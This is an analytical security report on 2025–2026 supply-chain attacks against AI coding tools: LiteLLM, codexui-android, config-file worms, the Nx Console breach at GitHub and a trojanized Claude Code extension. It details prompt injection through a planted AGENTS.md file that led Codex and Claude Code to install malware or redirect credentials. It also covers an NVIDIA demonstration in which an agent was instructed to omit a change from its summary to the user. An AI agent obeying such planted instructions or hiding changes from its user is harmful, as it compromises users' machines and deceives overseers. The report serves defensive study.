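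In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found that the malware was better adapted to its target than the March version. Besides the usual keys and passwords, it stole tokens for AI tools and the provider keys stored in a LiteLLM gateway's database. Every hour, a second component repeated the theft and fetched more code to run.

Jensen and Wang describe the October intruder only as a "threat actor". The shared key that linked the March attacks to TeamPCP is not evidence of who carried out the October intrusion. During containment, LiteLLM removed all but one trusted account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens. In November it stopped signing Docker images with a stored key.

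### Why reading the source of codexui-android would not have helped

The npm package codexui-android lets people operate Codex through a web page. It worked as advertised and had a public repository under active development. Eriksen found in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens* that each time the package started, it copied the file where Codex can store the user's login and sent the contents to a server whose name imitated Sentry, a common error-reporting service. The package also used the real Sentry, so a developer watching the network might have mistaken the theft for routine error reporting.

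The file contains several tokens, including one that renews access without another login. Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, says this token does not expire and whoever holds it can impersonate the user indefinitely. OpenAI's documentation advises people to treat the file like a password.

None of the code that stole the tokens was in the public repository. npm distributes the package that a publisher uploads and does not build it from the repository linked on the package's page. A user could therefore have read every line on GitHub, found nothing wrong and still installed the malicious code. Finding it required reading the downloaded package or comparing it with one built from the public source. Eriksen found the malicious code in the package, along with debugging files in which the author had commented that the tokens were "always" sent.

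In both LiteLLM attacks, the published packages differed from the code on GitHub. The March versions had no matching release there. For the October attack, Singh compared the source archive on PyPI with the public repository. The only meaningful difference was an added line in the archive that told the build tool to include an extra folder. The folder was in neither the archive nor the repository, but its malicious files were in the packages that users installed.

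Provenance makes such comparisons easier, but a malicious author can still publish harmful code openly or build the package from a second repository that nobody thinks to read.

### How many people used codexui-android, and who was responsible

Eriksen puts the package's downloads at 27,000 a week, and The Hacker News (2026), reporting in June, puts them at more than 29,000. Two Android apps from the same developer, with more than 50,000 and 10,000 downloads, also installed the package when they ran. They fetched the newest version, so a check of the apps before their release on Google Play would not have covered the code that later took the tokens.

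Both reports say that the package was harmless for about its first month and malicious for about another month. These periods can only be approximate, because the first version appeared on 10 April and Corgea, a security company, dates Aikido's report to 27 May, less than seven weeks later.

The author first said they had lost access to their npm account, which would mean that someone else had taken over the package. They soon replaced that statement with one saying they were investigating, had started removing "the affected functionality" and had shared no credentials with third parties. They did not explain why the package needed the tokens. The Hacker News found that the domain receiving the tokens also appeared on an X profile linked to the author, and that it had been registered two days after the package's first version. On this evidence, codexui-android is best classified as a malicious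 add-on to an unaltered Codex, like the email connector postmark-mcp.

### The evidence for stolen keys, read conversations and changed answers

All three cases are clear thefts of access. A stolen provider key lets an attacker use models at the owner's expense and sometimes exposes stored conversations. The Hacker News reports that Joe Leon of Aikido found that a deleted Google key could keep working for up to 23 minutes. If the key covered Google's Gemini models, its holder could download uploaded files and cached conversations during that time. Reading those conversations would not require control of a gateway.

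There is no comparable evidence that the attackers read or changed live traffic. The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran inside the gateway server, and both the March and October malware could fetch further code, so either could have led to such an attack. But Datadog and Singh describe only functions for stealing credentials, keeping access and running more code, and neither reports any alteration of prompts or answers. The server that supplied further code in March was returning only links to YouTube videos when Snyk examined it, though the attackers could have sent something else at another time. The codexui-android package also handled its users' conversations with Codex, but Eriksen reports only the theft of tokens.

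A bug in LiteLLM shows how easily a change to traffic could go unnoticed. For six days in July 2026, the gateway rearranged some of the messages that Claude Code sent to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. The answers were still correct, so nobody reading them would have noticed the change. According to LiteLLM, the only symptoms were a higher bill and less reuse of text that the provider had already processed. For the customers who reported the problem, reuse fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled.

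Deliberate alteration is a greater concern with third-party relays, which are gateways run by companies that resell model access. Customers cannot inspect the relay's software, and a project's settings file can direct an agent to a relay the user did not choose. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) studies the answers that relays return, how they handle tool permissions and the usage they bill for. It cites an industry brief by BazaarLink Research, which used 625 probes of 171 endpoints over 14 days to study resellers that substitute one model for another. Substitution changes the answers a customer receives, but it is a different offence from inserting harmful tool calls, and the sample size does not show how many resellers do either.

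*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a design called AEGIS, which runs the gateway in a protected area of a processor. This shields the traffic from the gateway's operator and can prove to users which program is running. In the paper's tests, AEGIS blocked all four malicious-gateway attacks. Users still have to decide whether the program is safe, and in October the program LiteLLM had signed was malicious.

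## Agent configuration files, 2025 to 2026: changing a tool without changing its program

An attacker can change what a coding agent does without touching its program, by changing its configuration files. In 2025, researchers found that Claude Code acted on some project settings before the user had agreed to anything. In spring 2026, two related worms called Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma wrote configuration files into software projects so that the worms' code would run again when somebody opened one of those projects. In October 2026, a security company reported a hostile instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder.

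### What the files can change

Configuration files in the user's home folder apply to every session, while those in a project folder are shared along with the code. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) point out in *Caught in the Hook* that anyone who can commit to a repository can therefore change Claude Code's settings for the whole team.

| What a file can set | Ordinary use | What an attacker could gain |
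|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Explaining how to test the project and which tools to use | A model that treats the attacker's text as guidance for the job |
| Permissions | Sparing the user repeated questions about routine actions | Actions or connectors that start without a question |
| Connectors | Giving a team the same access to a database or to GitHub | A program that runs when the agent starts |
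| Automatic actions (hooks) | Tidying the code's layout after each edit | A command that runs at a fixed moment, whatever the model does |
| The address for model requests | Sending requests through an organisation's gateway | The user's credential and conversations, and the chance to answer in the model's place |

Standing instructions do nothing unless the model follows them. The program applies the other settings itself.

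Some of these settings take effect at startup, so opening a folder can be enough to trigger them. An agent has to start a local connector before the model can use it, so it runs whatever command the file gives for starting it. Hooks can also run at startup. The VS Code editor has a similar feature, meant for jobs such as building and testing, that runs a task when the user opens a folder. A developer who downloads a stranger's project only to read it may therefore run code from it. Donenfeld and Vanunu add that developers tend to regard these files as information about a project rather than as code, so reviewers rarely check them as closely as code.

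### Claude Code and Amazon Q: settings that did not wait for consent

Between July and October 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point reported three flaws in the way Claude Code asks users to trust a new folder. Anthropic fixed all three before the details appeared in February 2026. On 5 November 2026, OffSeq's vulnerability tracker still listed the best known of them, CVE-2025-59536, as not known to be exploited.

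The earliest of the three concerned hooks. The researchers gave a test project a hook that opened the computer's calculator when a session began. Claude Code's trust question mentioned running files "with your permission", so they expected a second question before anything ran, but the calculator opened as soon as they clicked yes. Anthropic introduced a more explicit warning in August 2025.

The new warning said that a project's connectors might run commands, but a project could also contain a setting that approved its own connectors in advance. In CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code applied that setting as soon as it started, so the connector's code ran and the calculator opened on top of the trust question before the user had answered it. Since a fix on 22 September, Claude Code starts a project's connectors only after the user approves. AWS has patched a related flaw in Amazon Q Developer, CVE-2026-12957,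 which let configuration files in a project folder run commands.

CVE-2026-21852 allowed a project to redirect Claude Code's model requests to a different server, which would then receive the user's API key (the credential that Anthropic uses to identify and bill a customer). The researchers noticed that Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the full key, while the trust question was still on the screen. In their tests, a stolen key also gave access to files that colleagues had stored in the same shared workspace. Since 28 December 2025, Claude Code has waited for the user to trust the folder before sending anything.

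These fixes make Claude Code wait for an answer, but the user still has to judge whether the project deserves a yes.

### Mini Shai-Hulud, April and May 2026

On 29 April 2026, attackers released malicious versions of four npm packages that developers use to build applications for SAP's business software. Security companies attribute the release to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM. OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files* reports that the attackers published one package with a stolen npm token and the other three through trusted publishing. The project had set up trusted publishing to accept releases from anywhere in its repository, rather than only from a single pipeline on a protected branch.

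The packages ran an install script that stole credentials. The malware then wrote to as many as 50 branches in every repository the victim's GitHub account could access. It added a VS Code task that ran when somebody opened the folder, and a Claude Code hook that ran when a session started. A colleague who later opened the project in either program could run the malware without installing any of the four packages, and no step in the attack used a model.

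OpenSourceMalware reports that this first wave reached more than 1,000 repositories. The malware also created public repositories in victims' accounts to hold stolen data, and the figure does not separate these from projects with planted settings, so it only roughly indicates how many projects became dangerous to open.

OpenSourceMalware disputes other companies' claims that the method was novel. A campaign aligned with North Korea had used the same VS Code feature since late 2025, and researchers had traced it across more than 1,900 public repositories. The Claude Code hook was new, and it extended the attack to developers who opened a project in the agent instead of the editor.

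A second, larger wave began on 11 May. In six minutes the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications. VentureBeat reports that within 48 hours the campaign had grown to 403 malicious versions of 172 packages on npm and PyPI.

The planted settings also helped the malware stay on a machine after a developer uninstalled the bad package. npm keeps downloaded packages in their own folder, but the worm wrote its settings elsewhere in the project, where they ran the malware again each time the project was opened. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes the same pair of launchers and adds that the worm sent stolen data to a server disguised as a collector for routine performance data. The codexui-android package had hidden its thefts in a similar way.

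According to Tenable, both Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma also searched the user's home folder for AI tool settings. A hook there runs in every project, including ones the worm never reached. VentureBeat reports that Wiz found a background program that could wipe the home folder if the victim revoked the stolen tokens before isolating the computer.

### Miasma, June 2026

On 3 June 2026, attackers spreading Miasma, a worm that Tenable describes as a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, published 57 malicious packages in at least 286 versions on npm. The same day, they also pushed the worm directly into projects' source code on GitHub, as SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) documents. A developer who avoided every affected package could still get the worm by copying one of those projects. Trusted publishing and provenance did not prevent this, because they cover packages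 and these files came with the source code.

SafeDep, a software-security company, closely examined one of the commits, which was made to mantine-datatable, a component for showing tables on web pages. The commit's title described a routine dependency update and its author appeared to be GitHub's own automation, but it updated no dependencies. It added a 4.3 MB program that stole cloud, npm and GitHub credentials, and five small configuration files that started the program, one each through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, the Cursor editor, VS Code and the project's test command. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes two more launchers in other repositories, for the package managers Composer and Bundler.

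The program was too large for GitHub's code search to index, but the small launchers made it possible to find infected repositories. Anyone who read the commit would also have noticed the launchers, but SafeDep observes that almost nobody reviews files of this kind.

Microsoft was the best-known victim. The CyberSec Guru's *Miasma Worm Weaponizes AI Coding Agents* reports that the attackers used an active contributor's stolen access token. According to Hyrax's *Miasma* (2026), GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in 105 seconds on 5 June. That figure measures GitHub's response, not the speed of the worm, although Hyrax's summary says that the worm "hit" 73 repositories in that time. GitHub may have disabled some of them as a precaution.

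SafeDep's counts are the firmest evidence of scale. On 6 June it counted 121 affected repositories. Five days later it rechecked the published list of victims and ran a new search. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that 123 repositories, belonging to 56 accounts, still contained the working program on 665 branches. Almost all the repositories that owners had cleaned belonged to organizations with a security team, such as Microsoft. The counts do not show how many people opened an infected project or how many of them lost credentials.

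Someone later published Miasma's source code. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* lists poisoning AI tools' settings among Miasma's built-in functions, along with modules for attacking package registries and build pipelines. TeamPCP had earlier released the code of Mini Shai-Hulud, so others could have reused it, and the similarity between the two worms is weak evidence that the same people ran both.

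### A hostile instruction file in a Downloads folder

The worms used settings that the program applies automatically. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security reported a file that instead depended on a model to take effect. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, describes an alert from a customer's computer, where a coding agent was about to install an npm package called function-color. The package belonged to a known malware campaign, and Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

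The agent had taken the order from a file named AGENTS.md in the user's Downloads folder, where the agent had started. AGENTS.md is a common format for standing instructions, and Codex reads it at startup. Since September, Claude Code has also read it when a project has no instruction file in Claude's own format, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). This copy was aimed at Codex. The 13 KB file resembled ordinary engineering guidelines, and the instruction to install the package appeared near the end.

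Forever found nothing else on the customer's machine. Nobody knows who put the file there or how it arrived. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, points out that the campaign's malware targets Windows, but the file's instructions relied on a part of macOS, so the package might have done little damage on a Mac.

Everything else comes from Forever's laboratory. Weizman and Samet built a web page that saved an AGENTS.md file to a visitor's Downloads folder. Operating systems require confirmation before running a program from the internet, but a text file does not trigger that check. The download wasn't always as silent as Forever's summary suggests. David reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tested it, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without a prompt but displayed a notification, while Brave prompted the user first. The test shows that a website could have delivered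 the customer's file, but it doesn't establish that one did.

The researchers then ran the attacker's file with Codex on an isolated virtual machine. Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. Most of these runs used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. Codex added a connector to its own settings in the home folder, and the connector's start command then installed the package. Because those settings apply to the whole computer, the program would run the attacker's command again at the start of every later Codex session, without any further decision by the model.

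For Claude Code, Weizman and Samet wrote a different file, which asked the agent to change the address for model requests to that of a server they controlled, described in the file as a company gateway. Claude did so about 50% of the time, and the server then received the user's login token with each request. VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) explains that the server could also answer in the model's place and send commands for the agent to run. VPNLab gives a success rate of about half for that step too, and about a fifth for a version that used a subagent to run commands within the same session.

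The Claude Code test had the same effect as CVE-2026-21852, but here the agent itself made the change, after the user had started work. The test also showed that a model's answers could be rewritten, though only in a laboratory, and nobody has reported such rewriting from the LiteLLM attacks. The two success rates can't be used to rank the products because the files differed in wording and purpose, although Forever did find Claude Code harder to fool.

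Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Those customers are companies, so this does not mean that half of all users do it. As KIberblick points out, Forever also sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in making the habit look dangerous. The name of a known malicious package triggered Forever's alert, rather than the document's wording. Google Threat Intelligence Group says traditional security tools are "effectively blind" to this kind of text.

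### Who answers for a trusted folder

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is doing what its makers intended. It says the problem arises because websites can write to the Downloads folder, and the agent treats the contents as though the user had put them there. VPNLab reports that both companies advise people to start agents in a project's own folder, and that neither commented on the research. Starting an agent in Downloads goes against that advice, but people have ordinary reasons to do it, such as tidying the folder or working on a file that has just arrived.

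OpenAI had already taken a similar position on a demonstration by NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to test them. In the demonstration, a compromised dependency detected that it was running under Codex and wrote an instruction file for the agent. The file's instructions were to ignore the user's request, add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of the agent's summary. According to daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of any compromised dependency. NVIDIA accepts that such an attacker can already run code. OpenAI is right about the attacker's access, since the dependency could have damaged the project directly, but its answer addresses detection less fully. The developer's own agent would make the change, and a developer who relied on the agent's summary for review would not learn of it.

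AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) makes AWS responsible for supplying safeguards and customers responsible for adding controls that suit their environment. It also reports that injected instructions could make Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor, run code through its own settings files. AWS changed the default in August 2025, and Kiro's supervised mode now asks a person to confirm such actions. A similar rule for Codex's home settings would have given the user a chance to stop the attack that Forever reproduced, provided that the agent could not turn the rule off. That condition matters because the planted file also directed Codex to start a second session without approvals or a sandbox. Forever's claim that there is nothing to patch is therefore too strong.

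The makers' case is stronger for a stranger's project, where a trust prompt is useful because it lets the user look before anything runs. Donenfeld and Vanunu advise checking a project's hidden settings folders at that point, but SafeDep finds that developers usually click through the prompt without reading it. SafeDep's warnings are inconsistent about how much the prompt matters. In its June count, SafeDep says that opening an infected project runs the stealer with no further interaction, while *Config Files That Run Code* says that most tools ask for trust once beforehand. The second description better fits someone opening a project for the first time.

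The trust prompt does not protect people who already work on the project. They trusted the folder before the harmful files existed, and VS Code runs startup tasks in a trusted folder without asking again. A regular contributor to a project that Miasma had infected could therefore have fetched the latest changes, opened the folder as usual and run the worm without seeing a prompt. Codex has the same weakness. Markovic reports that it follows an instruction file only in folders it trusts, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there, and new files arrive in it all the time. OpenSourceMalware recommends reviewing every change to an AI tool's settings, as for code, and keeping a list of approved startup actions. Both measures apply to the files themselves rather than to the folder that holds them.

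A prompt about one folder also does not cover the settings in the home folder, which any program running under the user's account can alter. VPNLab warns that deleting a hostile instruction file does not reverse the changes an agent has already made by following it. The user has to find and undo those changes by hand, and replace any login token the agent may have sent.

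## Nx Console, May 2026: eighteen minutes in a marketplace and a breach at GitHub

The second wave of Mini Shai-Hulud also led to a breach at GitHub. On 11 May 2026, a malicious TanStack package stole a GitHub token from a contributor to Nx, the build tool that attackers had compromised the previous August. A week later, an attacker used that contributor's identity to release an altered version of Nx Console, the editor extension for Nx. It ran on a GitHub employee's computer, and the attacker copied thousands of GitHub's internal repositories.

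TanStack, Nx and GitHub have each published an account of their own part. Times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May, 10:49 | An outsider opens a pull request in a TanStack repository |
| 11 May, 11:29 | Code from the pull request leaves altered files in the build pipeline's cache |
| 11 May, 19:20 to 19:26 | The attacker publishes 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages |
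| 11 May, 20:43 | An Nx contributor installs one of them |
| 16 May, 00:04 | The attacker uses the contributor's GitHub token for the last time that Nx can see |
| 18 May, 12:30 | Nx Console 18.95.0 reaches Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace |
| 18 May, 12:33 | The same version goes live on Open VSX |
| 18 May, 12:47 | Nx withdraws it from Microsoft's marketplace |
| 18 May, 13:09 | Open VSX withdraws it |
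| 18 May, hour not published | GitHub detects the compromise of an employee's device |

### Malicious packages with accurate provenance

TanStack had an automatic job that measured how each pull request would affect the size of its packages. The job used the kind of trigger that had let an attacker into Nx in 2025, and it ran outsiders' code before anyone approved it. TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) explains that the job's author had tried to restrict it to read-only permissions. That restriction did not apply to the cache, which TanStack's release job also used. Cline's issue helper had also shared a cache with a release job.

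The attacker's code put altered files in the cache, and the attacker then emptied and closed the pull request. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted someone else's ordinary bug fix, which started a release. The release job loaded the altered files, and code in them copied the pipeline's short-lived publishing credential from memory and used it to upload packages directly to npm. Trusted publishing did not prevent the attack because the attacker did not need a stored npm token.

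The provenance of TanStack's malicious packages accurately listed the repository, release job and main branch they came from. It could not reveal that an outsider's code had got into the build. Checking for missing provenance, which had exposed the malicious packages in the first Nx attack, would therefore not have caught these.

Several reports described the packages as meeting Level 3 of SLSA, a framework that grades the security of software builds. SLSA (2026) disputes this and puts npm's provenance at Level 2, which ties a package to a source repository and a build service. At Level 3, the service must also keep signing credentials out of the build's reach and stop one build from tampering with another's cache. SLSA argues that such a service would have prevented the attack. That is convincing for the cache, but SLSA accepts that the unsafe trigger is outside its scope and that a rule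 requiring packages to come from the expected build service would have let these through.

The build records contained a warning. Both release runs failed their tests, so the pipeline skipped its own publishing step, yet new packages appeared on npm. SLSA says an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes, but TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. Linsley calls the failed tests lucky because they made the attack easier to notice.

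An outside researcher posted a full analysis at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. TanStack could not delete most of the packages itself, because npm doesn't let a publisher remove a package that others depend on. It had to ask npm's security team to remove them, and people could still install them in the meantime.

### A protection that the package manager ignored

The Nx contributor installed one of those packages almost an hour after the public warning, while working on a project outside Nx's own GitHub organisation. Hsu reports in Nx's *Postmortem* that this project was set to refuse any package less than seven days old. The TanStack package was 77 minutes old, but the project required version 10.14 of its package manager, pnpm. That version ignored the setting without giving a warning, because pnpm did not support the age limit until version 10.16.

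The malware took the token that GitHub's command-line tool uses to log in, and the attacker was using it within 74 seconds. Nx has not established whether the malware read the token from a file, requested it from the tool or copied it from memory. Nx staff were supposed to run the tool through the password manager 1Password, which supplies the token only when needed. Nobody checked that they did, and this contributor's computer was not set up that way.

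The attacker used a trusted bot's name to add a job designed to steal the Nx organisation's secrets, then deleted the records of job runs in several repositories. When TanStack published its advisory early the next day, Nx's internal repositories appeared clean, so the team did not realise the attack had affected Nx. GitHub's audit log recorded the deletions, but Nx was not monitoring the log for suspicious activity.

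On 15 May, someone used the token again with different software. Hsu suggests the thief had sold the token, changed tools or handed over to a second person. Hsu does not say which credential the attacker used to publish the extension. The last recorded use of the token was more than two days before the malicious release. Any core contributor could release Nx Console without another person's approval, so the attacker needed control of only one contributor's identity.

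### How eighteen minutes was long enough

Security Boulevard's *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) reports that the altered extension was on Microsoft's marketplace for 18 minutes. In Nx's timeline, the upload registered at 12:30 and the marketplace recorded the withdrawal at 12:48. Nx's summary gives about 11 minutes, counting from when a maintainer received an email about the release. The extension was available on Open VSX for about 36 minutes. OSV's *CVE-2026-48027* (2026) also gives the 18-minute figure, but its date is 19 May, a day later than the one Nx and GitHub give.

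The release passed the automatic checks at both marketplaces. Microsoft's marketplace emails publishers after every upload, and the maintainer who got the message knew no release was due. Open VSX doesn't send these emails, and the maintainer thought to check it only after dealing with Microsoft's marketplace.

Automatic updates made even this short period dangerous. According to Aikido, the marketplaces then had no waiting period between an update's release and its installation. VS Code checked for updates soon after it started and at least every 12 hours while it stayed open. Searching the marketplace or opening the list of extensions could also trigger a check. If the 12-hour checks were evenly spread, about one in 40 editors left running would have made one during those 18 minutes. Startup checks probably added many more, since 12:30 UTC on a Monday is 8:30 a.m. in New York.

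Nx Console had more than 2.2 million installations, so a small fraction of its users could still be a large number of people. The available counts of those who received version 18.95.0 are far apart:

| Source of the count | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's marketplace | Installations | 28 |
| Open VSX | Downloads, from 21 network addresses | 41 |
| Nx's own usage data | Times the extension started | About 6,000 |

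Nx and Microsoft had not reconciled these figures when Hsu wrote. One computer can start an extension several times, so 6,000 is not a count of affected computers. But Hsu notes that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates, which is how existing users would normally have received the release. The number of affected computers is therefore probably well above the two marketplaces' totals.

### What the extension looked for

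The altered extension worked normally, but on startup it also downloaded and ran a hidden program. Security Boulevard reports that this step was disguised as routine setup for an MCP server. According to Hsu, the program collected login keys and credentials for GitHub, npm, AWS, Google Cloud and other services. It also read data from 1Password if the user had an open session in its command-line tool.

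Security Boulevard reports that the malware also targeted Claude Code's configuration. Hsu does not mention AI tools when listing the stolen credentials, so the evidence that the attacker wanted these settings comes from outside Nx. The Nx malware of 2025 prompted AI models, but none of these accounts describes the 2026 malware doing so.

The program also left a backdoor on the computer, which Sophos found searched public changes on GitHub every hour for hidden commands and checked their signatures before running them. Uninstalling the extension would not necessarily have removed the backdoor, and Hsu advises victims to consider rebuilding their computers after replacing every exposed credential.

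### From an employee's computer to GitHub's repositories

GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) confirms that on 18 May the company detected a compromised employee device "involving a poisoned VS Code extension published by a third party". It does not name the extension, and outsiders were at first unsure which one it was. In Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido described Nx Console as a "completely separate" case.

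The Japanese version of GitHub's statement, *調査報告：GitHub Enterprise Serverサイニングキーローテーション* (Wales, 2026), identifies the poisoned extension by linking to Nx's security advisory. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) also names Nx Console 18.95.0 as the way in.

The evidence for the size of the theft is slightly weaker because the figure of about 3,800 repositories came from the attacker. GitHub calls it "directionally consistent" with its investigation so far, which supports the approximate scale, but has not published its own count. The Canadian alert states the figure as fact and says the repositories contained source code and internal configuration data.

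TeamPCP claimed responsibility, and Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* reports that the group was allegedly offering the repositories for $95,000. Help Net Security identifies TeamPCP as UNC6780, which Google later described as stealing tokens from build machines. GitHub did not name an attacker in its statement. It is also unclear whether the same people carried out every step, given the change of software on 15 May.

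The malicious TanStack packages harmed other companies more directly. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) lists OpenAI, Mistral AI and Grafana Labs among those affected, and SLSA reports that the worm spread to packages published under Mistral AI's name. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, traces its incident to the TanStack attack on 11 May, a week before the altered Nx Console existed.

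GitHub's case had an extra step in which the attack passed from TanStack to Nx Console through a person's credential. The extension did not need to include any TanStack code, so a review of its dependencies would have missed the connection, though such a review could help find projects that had installed a malicious package directly.

### What GitHub has and has not disclosed

GitHub found no evidence that the attacker had reached customer information stored outside its internal repositories, such as customers' own code. This does not rule out the theft of customer data, because some internal repositories contain customer information, including excerpts from support conversations. GitHub promised to notify customers if it found the theft had affected them.

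GitHub replaced its most important credentials on 18 and 19 May. On 26 May it announced that it was also replacing the key it uses to sign GitHub Enterprise Server, the version organisations run on their own machines. Administrators had to install the new public key before they could apply future updates. GitHub called the change a precaution and said the programs it hosts were valid, but did not say whether the attacker had obtained the old key. It also advised Enterprise Server customers to expect more frequent security updates in the coming months.

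In its statement, GitHub does not explain how the attacker got from the employee's device into the repositories. Sophos says the attacker used access to the device to copy them, but GitHub has not said which credentials the attacker used or how long the copying took. It also has not said whether the extension arrived through an automatic update, though the timing makes this likely. GitHub mentions no restrictions, before or after the breach, on which extensions employees may install. At the end of August, it was still promising a fuller report once its investigation was complete.

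### The reforms that did not reach Nx Console

After the 2025 attack, Nx required a second person to approve releases of its main npm packages. The 2026 attack did not affect those packages. The approval rule may have protected them, but Hsu does not report a failed attempt by the attacker to release one.

Nx had not applied the rule to its editor extension, which Hsu calls an oversight. The provenance checks Nx had added to the extension did not help either, because they cover only the version of Nx that the extension runs, and this time the extension itself was altered.

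Nx began requiring approval for more of its release jobs on the evening of 18 May. The next day it started requiring two administrators to approve each Nx Console release, and it moved other projects that publish to npm to trusted publishing. It now monitors its audit log for events such as deleted job records, and has pinned the third-party components used in its build jobs.

Nx has also banned staff from running GitHub's command-line tool directly on developers' computers. They must run it through a password manager, which keeps the token out of an ordinary file. This may not protect a developer whose 1Password is unlocked when malware runs, because the altered Nx Console also searched open 1Password sessions.

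TanStack removed the unsafe trigger, pinned its build components and cleared its caches. It also adopted phishing-resistant login methods and an automatic scanner for unsafe build settings, according to SLSA.

In June, VS Code introduced a two-hour delay for extension updates. This is longer than the altered Nx Console was available on either marketplace, but InfoQ quotes users who considered the delay too short because some compromises go unnoticed for days or weeks. SC Media reports that extensions from trusted publishers, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, are exempt and still update immediately.

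## Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026: a genuine extension replaced during delivery

On 29 October 2026, an attacker replaced two versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents. For about 11 hours, people who installed or updated the extension there could receive a copy containing a backdoor. The attacker first broke into Fireworks AI, one of Cursor's suppliers, and reached the marketplace from there partly by reading stored records of coding-agent sessions. The attacker did not need access to Anthropic's accounts, source code or build pipeline.

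### One version number, two different files

Cursor's editor is based on VS Code but downloads extensions from Cursor's own marketplace, which takes them from Open VSX and delivers them from a cache of stored copies. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, the attacker put altered copies of versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 directly into this cache. The altered copies were never on Open VSX, so the same version number could refer to Anthropic's file on Open VSX or the attacker's file in Cursor.

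When an attacker released an altered Nx Console in May, an automatic email about the release alerted a maintainer. In October nobody published a release, so Anthropic received no unexpected email and had no new registry entry to notice. The altered extension also kept Anthropic's name and identifier. The most direct way to detect the change was to compare the delivered file with the original, for example by checksum or signature.

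The altered copies were available from about 09:27 to 20:35 UTC, which covered most of the working day on the US east coast. Cursor says that at most 5,000 users may have received one. That figure is based on requests for the affected versions that day, and Cursor has not published how many computers ran the code. Jenn Gile, co-founder of the research group OpenSourceMalware, warned in The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) that automatic updates could have delivered the altered copies. Some users may therefore have received one just by leaving their editor open.

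Cursor's *Security notice*, dated 29 October, listed only version 2.1.313. Cursor added 2.1.312 the next day, in an update that also appears in the Japanese version, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*. The update moved the original Windows checksum from 2.1.313 to 2.1.312 and listed new Windows and macOS checksums for 2.1.313. An administrator who had searched only for the first day's checksums would have missed both 2.1.313 files, but the first notice also described other traces to look for, including the attacker's login key.

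### What the altered extension did

OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that only one file differed from the genuine extension. The attacker had inserted 66 lines above Anthropic's code in that file and left the bundled Claude Code program unchanged. The added lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the user never started a conversation with Claude, and no model took part in the attack. The added code also suppressed most of its errors, so Claude Code would keep working normally even when parts of the attack failed.

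The code sent the attacker the computer's name, the username, the operating system, the current folder, the public IP address and the user's Git email address. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked as if they held keys or passwords. Paul McCarty, who had tested the AI prompts from the first Nx attack, told The Hacker News that the names alone can reveal which cloud providers and types of credential a developer uses.

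The main aim was remote login through SSH. The code added the attacker's key to the keys accepted for the user's account, labeled to look like part of a routine monitoring service. It then tried to turn on the computer's SSH login service and open a reverse tunnel, which is an outgoing connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's server that the attacker can use to reach the login service. This method can get around firewalls because they often block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

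The code installed a separate background program to keep the connection open. The program started when the computer booted or the user logged in, and it tried to reconnect about every 60 seconds.

### Why remote login usually failed

The attacker needed an accepted key, a running login service and a tunnel. On most computers the login service was not running, and turning it on requires administrator rights, which an editor extension normally lacks.

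The attacker also made programming mistakes. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, explains that on a Mac the code first checked whether remote login was off. macOS does not give an ordinary user that information, and the code took the refusal to mean that the service was already on. On Windows, it tried to start the service through a command program that Windows does not normally have. The tunnel could still connect to the attacker's server, but nothing at the victim's end would accept a login.

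Cursor wrote in its first notice that this step would fail except in "highly unusual circumstances" where someone had started Cursor with administrator rights. That is too reassuring for people who already used remote login. Hall points out that the attacker's key and tunnel could give access if a Mac's owner had turned on remote login before the attack or did so afterwards. Cursor's instructions allow for this possibility by telling every affected user to clean the computer and replace the credentials on it.

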